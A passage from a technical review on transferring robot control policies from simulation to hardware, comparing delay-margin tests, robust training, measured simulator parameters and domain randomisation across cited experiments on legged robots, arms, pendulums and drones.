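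With no extra delay, the bounding policies followed the commanded speed slightly better than the economical ones, with errors of 0.17 and 0.19 metres per second. An extra delay of 20 milliseconds, which was absent from training, raised the error to 0.47 for the bounding policies but only 0.26 for the economical ones. Both were trained with the same variations, so the difference must come from the way the robots moved. A developer who wants calmer commands can penalise power or abrupt changes directly instead of relying on a side effect of noise.

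Some policies also tolerate a delay missing from the simulator without any such measure. Yin and colleagues measured about 40 milliseconds between a camera image and the resulting command on their robot arm. They had not randomised this latency in training, yet the arm moved smoothly. When they raised the policy's computing time to 60 milliseconds, the arm jittered and performance dropped substantially. The policy issues ten commands a second, so 40 milliseconds is less than half a control step. If the 60 milliseconds came on top of the 35 for the camera and image processing, the total was 95, almost a full step. Training had also included short motor delays, so these results are weak evidence that unrelated training variation protects against delay.

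### Measuring a delay margin without a model

A developer does not have to guess how much delay a policy tolerates. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, describe a test that needs no equations of motion:

1. Choose a list of delays and a definition of success, such as keeping a pendulum within a few degrees of upright.
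2. Start the machine near its target and run the policy on observations that are d seconds old.
3. Wait for the initial movement to settle, then check whether the machine stays within the limits.
4. If it does, try a longer delay, and if not, a shorter one.

Halving the remaining list after each test narrows 16 candidate delays to one in about four tests. On hardware, the measured delay is what the policy tolerates on top of the delay the machine already has. The same method gives the gain margin if software multiplies the command by a factor instead of delaying the observation.

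The halving is reliable only if longer delays are always worse. That is true for most loops, but some, like Mirkin's example earlier, become stable again at a longer delay. A search that tested that longer delay first would miss the unstable range below it. Policies that use their past commands to predict can also fail when the delay is shorter than in training. Testing the delays in order takes more runs but catches both kinds of failure.

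Turchetta and colleagues used the test to choose controllers for a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pendulum attached to its end. The controller multiplies the two angles and their rates of change by adjustable gains. A search program tried 200 settings of the gains in simulation. One version of the search looked only for high reward, while the others also looked for a large delay margin or for a controller that still worked when its commands were much weaker. A setting counted as stable for a given delay or gain if the arm stayed within 8 degrees and the pendulum within 4 degrees during the last second of each of five 5-second runs.

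The researchers trained five controllers in each way and ran each one five times on the real pendulum in four conditions. The table shows how often the pendulum fell beyond 20 degrees.

| Condition on the real pendulum | Chosen for reward only | Reward and delay margin | Reward and gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Noise added to motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise added to angle readings | 80% | 20% | 0% |
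| Pendulum 2 grams heavier | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The controllers chosen for their gain margin never failed, even though the search had used no extra weight. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the gain margin worked better because its results vary less between repeated tests. Each column has only five controllers, so the ranking of the two margins is less certain than the advantage of using either over none.

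They also trained two controllers directly on the hardware, one for reward only and a robust one for reward and gain margin. With 9 grams added to the pendulum, the reward-only controller failed in all five runs and the robust controller in none. With 5 grams added and noise on both motor and sensors, neither failed, and the reward-only controller had the better average reward (−0.259 against −0.366). The paper's claim that the robust controller consistently did better therefore does not hold for this last condition.

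A delay test has to run with the loop closed. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) tests a recurrent and an ordinary network with up to 320 milliseconds of extra delay in their joint readings. The recurrent network kept producing a regular gait, while the ordinary network's movements shrank. But both networks received recorded observations, so their commands had no effect on what they observed next. A program that ignored its sensors and repeated a fixed gait would pass this test, but a robot running it might still fall when it hit a bump.

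### Building a margin into training

Measuring a margin afterwards shows whether a policy is fragile, and a few training methods aim for a margin from the start. One changes how training weighs bad outcomes. *Risk-sensitive* linear control, which Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022) study in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, replaces the average cost of a run of τ steps by

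(2γ²/τ) × log E[exp(total cost / 2γ²)]

where E is the average over the random disturbances and γ is a positive constant. The exponential makes rare, very expensive runs count for more, and a smaller γ strengthens the effect.

Minimising this cost gives the same controller as a game against an opponent who chooses the disturbances and is penalised γ² for each unit of squared disturbance. The opponent's best choice at each moment is proportional to the state. Unlike ordinary noise, such a disturbance depends on the loop's behaviour, much as a model error does. The loop is therefore guaranteed to remain stable for every model error whose size, meaning the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, is at most 1/γ.

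In a simulated cart with a pole, Cui and colleagues set γ = 10 and scaled disturbances by a factor of 0.001. With these values, the guarantee covers an error in motor strength of only about 0.5 percent, though the real tolerance may be much larger. A smaller γ would guarantee more, but below a certain value no controller can meet the requirement. The method also assumes that the controller receives the complete state, so it does not address the partial measurements that cause the trouble in Doyle's example. The simulations did not include a delay.

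Neural networks can also have guaranteed margins, at least for nearly linear machines. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, check the network after each training step. If they cannot prove that it has the required disk margin, they replace it with the closest network for which they can. They trained a network to steady a flexible rod on a simulated cart, requiring it to tolerate a gain change of 3 decibels (about 40 percent up or 30 percent down) and to have a phase margin of 20 degrees.

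Two kinds of network without guaranteed margins scored about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000. The network with guaranteed margins scored about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee scored about 1,500. Robustness again lowered the score, but less for the network than for the linear controller. Junnarkar and colleagues proved the margins for a model with a rigid rod, but the simulated rod bends, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the system on which they trained. *React to Surprises* (2025) takes a related approach for nonlinear machines with partial measurements, restricting training to a family of networks that all keep the loop stable by construction.

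## Should these parameters be measured and fixed, or varied during training?

Venkataraman and Seiler's controllers became more robust when the motor gain varied in training, but they performed worse at the correct gain. A developer who can measure the gain may prefer to train at the measured value and avoid that loss of performance. If the value is uncertain, training can cover a range instead. The policy then either responds the same way across the range, or estimates the current value from its recent observations and commands and adapts to it.

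A cart whose motor strength, g, is uncertain shows how these approaches differ. On each move, the cart travels g times the distance the policy commands. It starts 10 centimetres from a target and makes two moves.

Suppose an engineer measures g = 0.8 and trains a policy at that value. The policy learns to command 1.25 times the remaining distance, which brings the cart to the target in one move. A policy trained with g anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 can't do this if it has no information about g. Commanding exactly the remaining distance is a good compromise, because each move removes at least half of the error. A policy trained on the same range but with a memory can do better. After the first move, it calculates g by dividing the distance covered by the distance commanded, then makes an exact second move.

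The table shows how far the cart is from the target after two moves.

| Training | Real g is 0.8 | Real g is 1.2 | Real g is 0.8, observations one step late |
|---|---|---|---|
| g fixed at 0.8 | 0 cm | 2.5 cm | 10 cm |
| g varied, no memory | 0.4 cm | 0.4 cm | 6 cm |
| g varied, inferred from the first move | 0 cm | 0 cm | 14 cm |

The policy with fixed g is quickest if the measurement is right and least accurate if g has changed. The last column adds a delay that none of the policies trained with. After the first move, the delayed observation still shows the cart at the start, so the policy that infers g calculates that the motor is not working. If it then uses 0.5, the lowest value it trained with, it doubles its command and overshoots more than the others. It treats the delay as a weak motor because motor strength was the only thing that varied in training.

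### Training at measured values

A policy trained with the correct parameter values does not have to handle other values. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, apply this idea to legged robots with a method called PACE. They hang the robot in the air so its legs swing freely, then command the joints to follow sine waves of rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds. The joint encoders record the movement, so the method needs no torque sensors.

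A computer then sends the same commands to 4,096 copies of the simulated robot, each with different parameter values. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the values that bring the simulated joint angles closest to the recorded ones. Each joint has four parameters: inertia, damping that grows with speed, constant friction and an angle offset. A single delay applies to the whole robot, so a robot with 12 joints has 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 parameters. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

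The fitted delay was 7.5 milliseconds on both ANYmal and Tytan, two four-legged robots that weigh a little over 50 kilograms each. That is exactly three steps of their 400-hertz control loop, so the search may have resolved the delay only to whole steps. The estimate for ANYmal is less certain than Tytan's because ANYmal's mounting limited the test movements to 2 hertz. At that frequency, the delay adds a phase lag of only about 5 degrees, which the search could easily have fitted as damping instead. Tytan's tests went up to 8 hertz, where the same delay adds about 22 degrees.

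Some parameters can't be identified together from joint angles, however long the recording. If a joint's inertia, damping, friction and position-controller gains all doubled, the joint would move exactly as before. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore treat the controller gains as known and fit only the rest.

They tested the result by training three walking policies for ANYmal with the same rewards. The policy trained without an actuator model failed on the robot, which a crane had to catch. A policy trained with a learned actuator network, a newer version of Hwangbo and colleagues' model, walked at about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1. The policy trained with the fitted parameters did equally well, although the fit used only about 20 seconds of encoder data.

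Bjelonic and colleagues fixed only the robot's own dynamics when they trained these policies. They varied the ground friction, pushed the robot at random and added white noise to the observations. They did not train a comparable policy with varied robot dynamics, so the experiment shows that ANYmal can walk without such variation, but not whether the variation would have helped or hurt.

They also argue that accurate parameters save energy, because the policy can use a straighter-legged gait that depends on precise control. ANYmal used 32 percent less energy per unit of weight and distance than in their earlier work. But the earlier figure comes from an older version of the robot with a different controller, and the air was 16 degrees warmer that day. It is therefore unclear how much of the saving comes from accurate parameters.

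Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, also fit a simulator to encoder recordings. Their simulator computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the simulated movement, and they use these derivatives to improve the fit step by step. They first tested this on a single motor with a 210:1 gearbox. A gearbox multiplies the motor's inertia at the joint by the square of the gear ratio, here 44,100, so a simulator that leaves out this inertia can be badly wrong.

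On new recordings, a model with three fitted parameters predicted the joint angle with an average error of 8.7 milliradians, or half a degree. A neural network trained on torque measurements from a test stand had an error of 14.2 milliradians. The stand mostly measured the motor at steady speeds, where inertia has no effect. An evolutionary search over the same three parameters was as accurate as the derivative-based method, so the improvement came from recording realistic movements rather than from the search method. Derivatives become useful for larger models, such as a neural network with about 1,200 parameters, which reduced the error to 7.5 milliradians.

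The researchers then fitted joint inertia, friction and damping for a walking robot called miniPi and trained one policy with the fitted values and one with the simulator's defaults. Each policy walked ten times for seven seconds. The robot covered 1.64 metres on average with the first policy and 1.12 with the second, and it turned away from its initial heading by 27 degrees instead of 109. The fitted values did much better than the unmeasured defaults, but neither policy trained with varied parameters. There was also only one policy for each set of values, so the ten runs don't show how much the result depends on chance in training.

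*KlaskTron* comes closer to a direct comparison. Its policies succeeded when trained with a learned actuator model and no domain randomisation, but failed when trained with ideal actuators and domain randomisation. The robot plays a tabletop game by moving a magnet under the board. The learned model predicts velocity from the last ten steps (0.2 seconds), with a typical error of 0.013 metres per second. Its training data included speeds of up to 0.7 metres per second, and the policy was limited to 0.4 metres per second in each direction, so the policy's speeds stayed within the range of the data.

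The comparison changes both the actuator model and the randomisation, and the researchers give no figures for the failed policies. It is good evidence that varied parameters couldn't replace a realistic actuator model on this machine. Testing whether variation helps once the model is realistic would have required training policies on the learned model with and without varied parameters, then running both on the robot. No such hardware comparison seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although it would settle much of the dispute for a given machine.

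### A measurement budget in simulation

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares the two approaches directly, but with a second simulator in place of a real machine. The task is to swing up and balance a pendulum. The "real" pendulum is twice as heavy and 1.5 times as long as an engineer would assume. The learner can apply random torques to it in a number of test runs, estimate its mass and length from noisy velocity readings, and then train with those values fixed at the estimates or varied over a range around them. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, where higher (less negative) is better.

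| Values used in training | Return on the "real" pendulum |
|---|---|
| Assumed mass and length | −771 |
| Range of ±50 percent around the assumed values | −764 |
| Whole plausible range, which includes the true values | −749 |
| Estimates from 10 test runs | −344 |
| Estimates from 50 test runs | −337 |

Ten test runs eliminated nearly all of the avoidable loss. Training over the whole plausible range helped very little, even though the range contained the true values, because a single policy had to control pendulums that need very different handling. Rizvi and Tomar add that this policy may have needed more than the 75,000 training steps they gave it.

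The estimates did not have to be accurate. The return stopped improving long before the 50th test run, and even after 50 runs the estimates' average distance from the true values was 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the assumed values. In this task, a policy trained at a single, somewhat wrong estimate did much better than one trained over a wide range that contained the true values.

Adding a range of ±50 percent around the estimates lowered the return by 165 to 198, while a range of ±20 percent lowered it by only 18 to 35. That smaller loss could be worth accepting to protect against a parameter that changes later, but the "real" pendulum never changed, so the experiment could not test that protection.

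Rizvi and Tomar stress that their setting favours measurement, because the simulator contains the correct equations, only two parameters are unknown, and the only measurement error is random noise. They expect wide parameter ranges to be more useful for real machines, which also have effects that the simulator lacks, such as latency, backlash and unmodelled friction.

### Training over a range

The case for varying parameters during training is strongest when one measurement can't capture them. Sensor bias can change every time a robot starts, friction depends on the object the robot touches, and motors behave differently as they warm up. A simulator with one fixed value for each would be wrong most of the time. Varying the parameters also requires no test equipment or recordings, at least in principle.

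In an influential early demonstration, *Sim to real transfer of robotic control with dynamics randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) varied the simulator's dynamics while training a policy for a robot arm to push an object to a target. The policy performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation. Figures cited by Sandha and colleagues show that much of that success depended on the random time steps. Peng and colleagues reported that their policies could adapt to dynamics quite different from those in training and tolerated significant calibration errors.

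OpenAI varied simulator parameters during training to teach a robot hand to turn objects between its fingers, and later to solve a Rubik's cube. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) call this perhaps one of the method's biggest successes, but complain that such publications understate the work involved, because they often list only the final ranges and leave out the trial and error that produced them. A range that works for one task may not suit another, so developers often need real tests to choose one, which partly cancels the effort supposedly saved by not measuring the parameters.

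Later researchers asked whether the variation was necessary. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot, to trot and pace (swing the two legs on one side together) without varying the simulated dynamics. The policies worked on the real robot, although earlier researchers had failed to transfer similar gaits to it directly.

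The researchers then increased the latency in steps until the robot could no longer stay upright for ten seconds. The policies tolerated about 17 milliseconds in simulation and 16 on the robot. Laikago's actual latency is typically below 4 milliseconds, so the policies already had a comfortable margin.

Another timing difference may have helped. In training, each command lasted about 26 milliseconds, but on the robot the policy issued a new one every 4 milliseconds. The average age of a held command therefore fell from 13 milliseconds to 2. Even with the robot's latency and the roughly 2.5 milliseconds added by a light command filter, the real loop reacted faster than the simulated one. The long command interval had added a substantial delay to training, although no one treated that delay as a parameter.

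Varying a parameter that mattered did help. A policy trained with random latencies of up to 20 milliseconds tolerated 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. But varying mass, inertia, motor-controller gain and latency together made the policy more conservative than this robot required, and its top trotting speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, again both in simulation and on the robot.

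Xie and colleagues also removed the body's velocity from the observations of some pacing policies and made the joint controllers four times as stiff for some trotting policies. The table shows the largest latency and the largest steady sideways push that the policies survived in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Latency tolerated | Sideways push tolerated | Worked on the robot |
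|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, standard | 17 ms | 43 N | yes |
| Pace, no velocity | 12 ms | 22 N | no |
| Pace, no velocity, dynamics varied | 38 ms | 13 N | no |
| Trot, standard | 17 ms | 50 N | yes |
| Trot, stiff joints | 17 ms | 18 N | no |
| Trot, stiff joints, dynamics varied | 41 ms | 12 N | no |

The variation more than doubled the latency the policies tolerated but did not help them cope with a push, and none of the altered policies worked on the robot. Without velocity readings, the pacing robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell over. With stiff joints, the trotting robot sometimes kicked backwards when a foot had not reached the ground by the expected time. A softer joint gives way when a contact comes early or late. Neither failure had much to do with latency, so training with more latency could not prevent them.

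This is consistent with Tan and colleagues needing simulated latency for Minitaur, whose policy-loop latency would be right at the limit of what Laikago's standard policies tolerated. The robots differ too much to compare the numbers closely, but Xie and colleagues also cite Minitaur's latency and ANYmal's actuators as cases that call for extra modelling or variation.

### Inferring the parameters while running

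In principle, a policy that infers the current parameters can cover a wide range without being cautious everywhere. The two main ways to build one are to give the network a memory and let it learn what to store, as Peng and colleagues did, or to train a separate network that estimates the parameters and passes the estimates to the policy.

Valassakis and colleagues tested both fixed and varied parameters on a real Sawyer robot arm, which either moved its hand to a point (reaching) or pushed a block to one. They first fitted the simulated arm's controller gains, damping and friction to recorded movements. They trained some policies only at these fixed values. For others, they varied 56 to 67 simulator parameters or applied random forces to the arm and the block. They trained a final group with random forces, observation noise and delays. The table gives success rates on the robot over 21 attempts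 per policy and task.

| Training | Reaching, no memory | Reaching, memory | Pushing, no memory | Pushing, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 19% | 0% | 19% | 10% |
| Parameters varied | 62% | 14% | 33% | 33% |
| Random forces | 86% | 10% | 81% | 38% |
| Random forces, noise and delay | 71% | 29% | 38% | 14% |

Fixed values did badly here, even though the researchers had fitted the arm's dynamics. This is the clearest hardware evidence against simply measuring the parameters and fixing them, but the researchers had measured only part of the system. The fixed simulator had no observation noise or delay, and its friction values for the block and table were educated guesses.

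Memory never improved the success rate and usually lowered it sharply. With varied parameters, the policy with memory reached the target in 99 percent of simulated attempts but in only 14 percent of real ones. A likely explanation is that it had learned to recognise patterns that identify the parameters in the simulator but mean something else on the real arm, as with the cart whose observations arrived late. The researchers suggest that the episodes, which lasted only six to eight seconds, may also have been too short to infer much, and that memory policies may need more careful tuning.

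Separate estimators did no better. One method let the arm make ten exploratory moves, then gave the policy a ten-number summary of the result. The policy reached the target in 97 percent of simulated attempts and 5 percent of real ones. Another method estimated the simulator parameters directly, and its estimates were off by an average of 11 to 13 percent of each parameter's range. Its policy failed at reaching even in simulation, so its failure on the robot is weak evidence about transfer. Valassakis and colleagues point out that estimating the parameters may have no unique answer, since different combinations can produce the same movement. For example, a heavier block on a slippery table can require about the same force as a lighter one on a rough table.

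A policy is better at inferring quantities when there are only a few of them and its observations contain clear evidence of them. Memory helped Sandha and colleagues' simulated runner when only the timing varied, but giving the policy the measured timing directly helped more.

The success of random forces on the Sawyer arm is harder to reconcile with the Minitaur experiments, in which strong pushes did not make up for missing latency. The type of machine probably matters. The Sawyer arm has its own joint controllers and doesn't fall over if it reacts badly, and the policy sends it only ten commands a second. An error in the simulated dynamics mostly moves the arm slightly off course, much as a random force would. On a balancing robot, the same kind of error can make the feedback loop unstable. Random forces were also much easier to tune. Their 7 to 13 settings took a few hours to choose,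 while the varied parameters took several days.

### Choosing for each parameter

These results conflict less if developers choose separately for each parameter. They can start by changing one value at a time in simulation until the trained policy fails, then compare that tolerance with the value's plausible error. Laikago's policies tolerated 17 milliseconds of latency and faced less than 4, so neither measuring latency precisely nor varying it was worth much effort. If the plausible error is close to or above the tolerance, it is usually better to measure first, because that narrows the range that training has to cover.

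The choice also depends on how much the value changes after it is measured. Bjelonic and colleagues write that one set of fitted parameters works for different ANYmal robots, but wear and firmware changes can leave small errors. They list temperature and ageing as limitations of their method and suggest adjusting the inertia and damping slightly while the robot runs. Their fits also depended on whether the motor's built-in friction compensation was switched on, so the settings have to be the same during measurement and use.

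Cheap hardware varies more. In *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors*, Gronauer, Kissel and colleagues (2022) note large differences between the parts of the small Crazyflie drone. They therefore both measured parameters and varied them within a narrow range. They used about an hour of flight data to estimate the ratio of thrust to weight, the time constant of the motors and the total latency. During training, they varied the thrust ratio, motor time constant, mass, inertia and several other values by ±10 percent. They did not list latency among the varied parameters.

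Their results show that an estimate can depend on how engineers obtain it. The fitting program started a simulated flight from a recorded state and compared it with the recorded flight for a set time. Comparisons of 0.1 seconds gave an estimated latency of 6 milliseconds, with a large spread between trials. Comparisons of 0.3 seconds or longer consistently gave 18 milliseconds. The motors take about 0.1 seconds to respond, so very short comparisons contain little information for distinguishing a slow motor from a late command. A developer who relied only on the short comparisons and varied the result by 10 percent would have used a range of 5.4 to 6.6 milliseconds, which excludes 18 milliseconds.

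A range has to reflect the real uncertainty, including the possibility that its centre is wrong. In Rizvi and Tomar's experiment, a range of ±50 percent around the assumed mass of 1 reached only 1.5, but the true mass was 2. When they made the pendulum differ even more from the assumptions, a wide range did help a learner that had no measurements. Repeating a measurement on several machines, at different temperatures and with different methods is a better way to choose a range's width than picking a round percentage.

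Wider ranges usually reduce performance, as with Laikago's top speed. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism of overly broad ranges. The loss depends on how differently the policy has to act across the range. It is small if one response works well everywhere, but if a strong motor and a weak one need different commands, as with the cart, a policy without memory has to compromise.

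Gronauer and colleagues found that drone policies that set the thrust of each motor needed a more accurate simulator than policies that set the drone's desired rotation rate or tilt and left the motors to a conventional controller. A developer who can't measure the motors well can therefore have the policy issue these higher-level commands, provided that the conventional controller is fast enough for the task.

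*AdaDexTrack* (2026), which trains a robot arm and hand to manipulate objects, fitted each joint's stiffness and damping to its recorded response to sine-wave commands. Training still varied the robot's dynamics and observations, but used larger ranges for the mass and friction of the objects. Measuring the joints once is worthwhile because they stay the same from one task to the next, whereas the robot may meet an object that nobody has measured.

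### Effects that no parameter represents

Varying a parameter changes only the numbers in the simulator's existing equations, so no choice of mass or friction will add a missing delay or rate limit.

Measuring parameters cannot correct for a limit that the model omits. In Bjelonic and colleagues' running tests, ANYmal reached about 4 metres per second in simulation but only 3 on hardware, because the battery could not supply more than 32 amperes. None of the fitted parameters limits the total current, so neither a better fit nor a wider range would have revealed the problem. Bjelonic and colleagues plan to add voltage and current limits to the model.

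Fitting can also hide an omission in the simulator's model by distorting another parameter. On Tytan, the fitted inertia of one hip joint was about four times what the motor and its control software should produce. Bjelonic and colleagues attribute most of the difference to a design file that underestimated the leg's inertia. The inflated value makes the simulated joint move correctly, but only for movements like those in the recording.

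A learned actuator model can represent effects that nobody has written an equation for, but other physical effects can still cause errors. In *KlaskTron*, only magnets connect the game piece to the moving carriage, and the piece lags about 0.4 centimetres behind when it changes direction. The developers consider this lag the main physical contributor to the robot's remaining misses, which are typically 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres.

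Kovalev and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much of an error comes from the equations rather than the parameter values. They let a program choose any torque at every time step, with no actuator model, to match a recorded movement as closely as possible. The error fell to 2.9 milliradians, compared with 8.7 for the model with three fitted parameters. Some of that difference arises because a program with so much freedom also fits the noise in the recording. But if a large difference remains after allowing for noise, no values of the existing parameters will remove it, and the actuator model needs another term.
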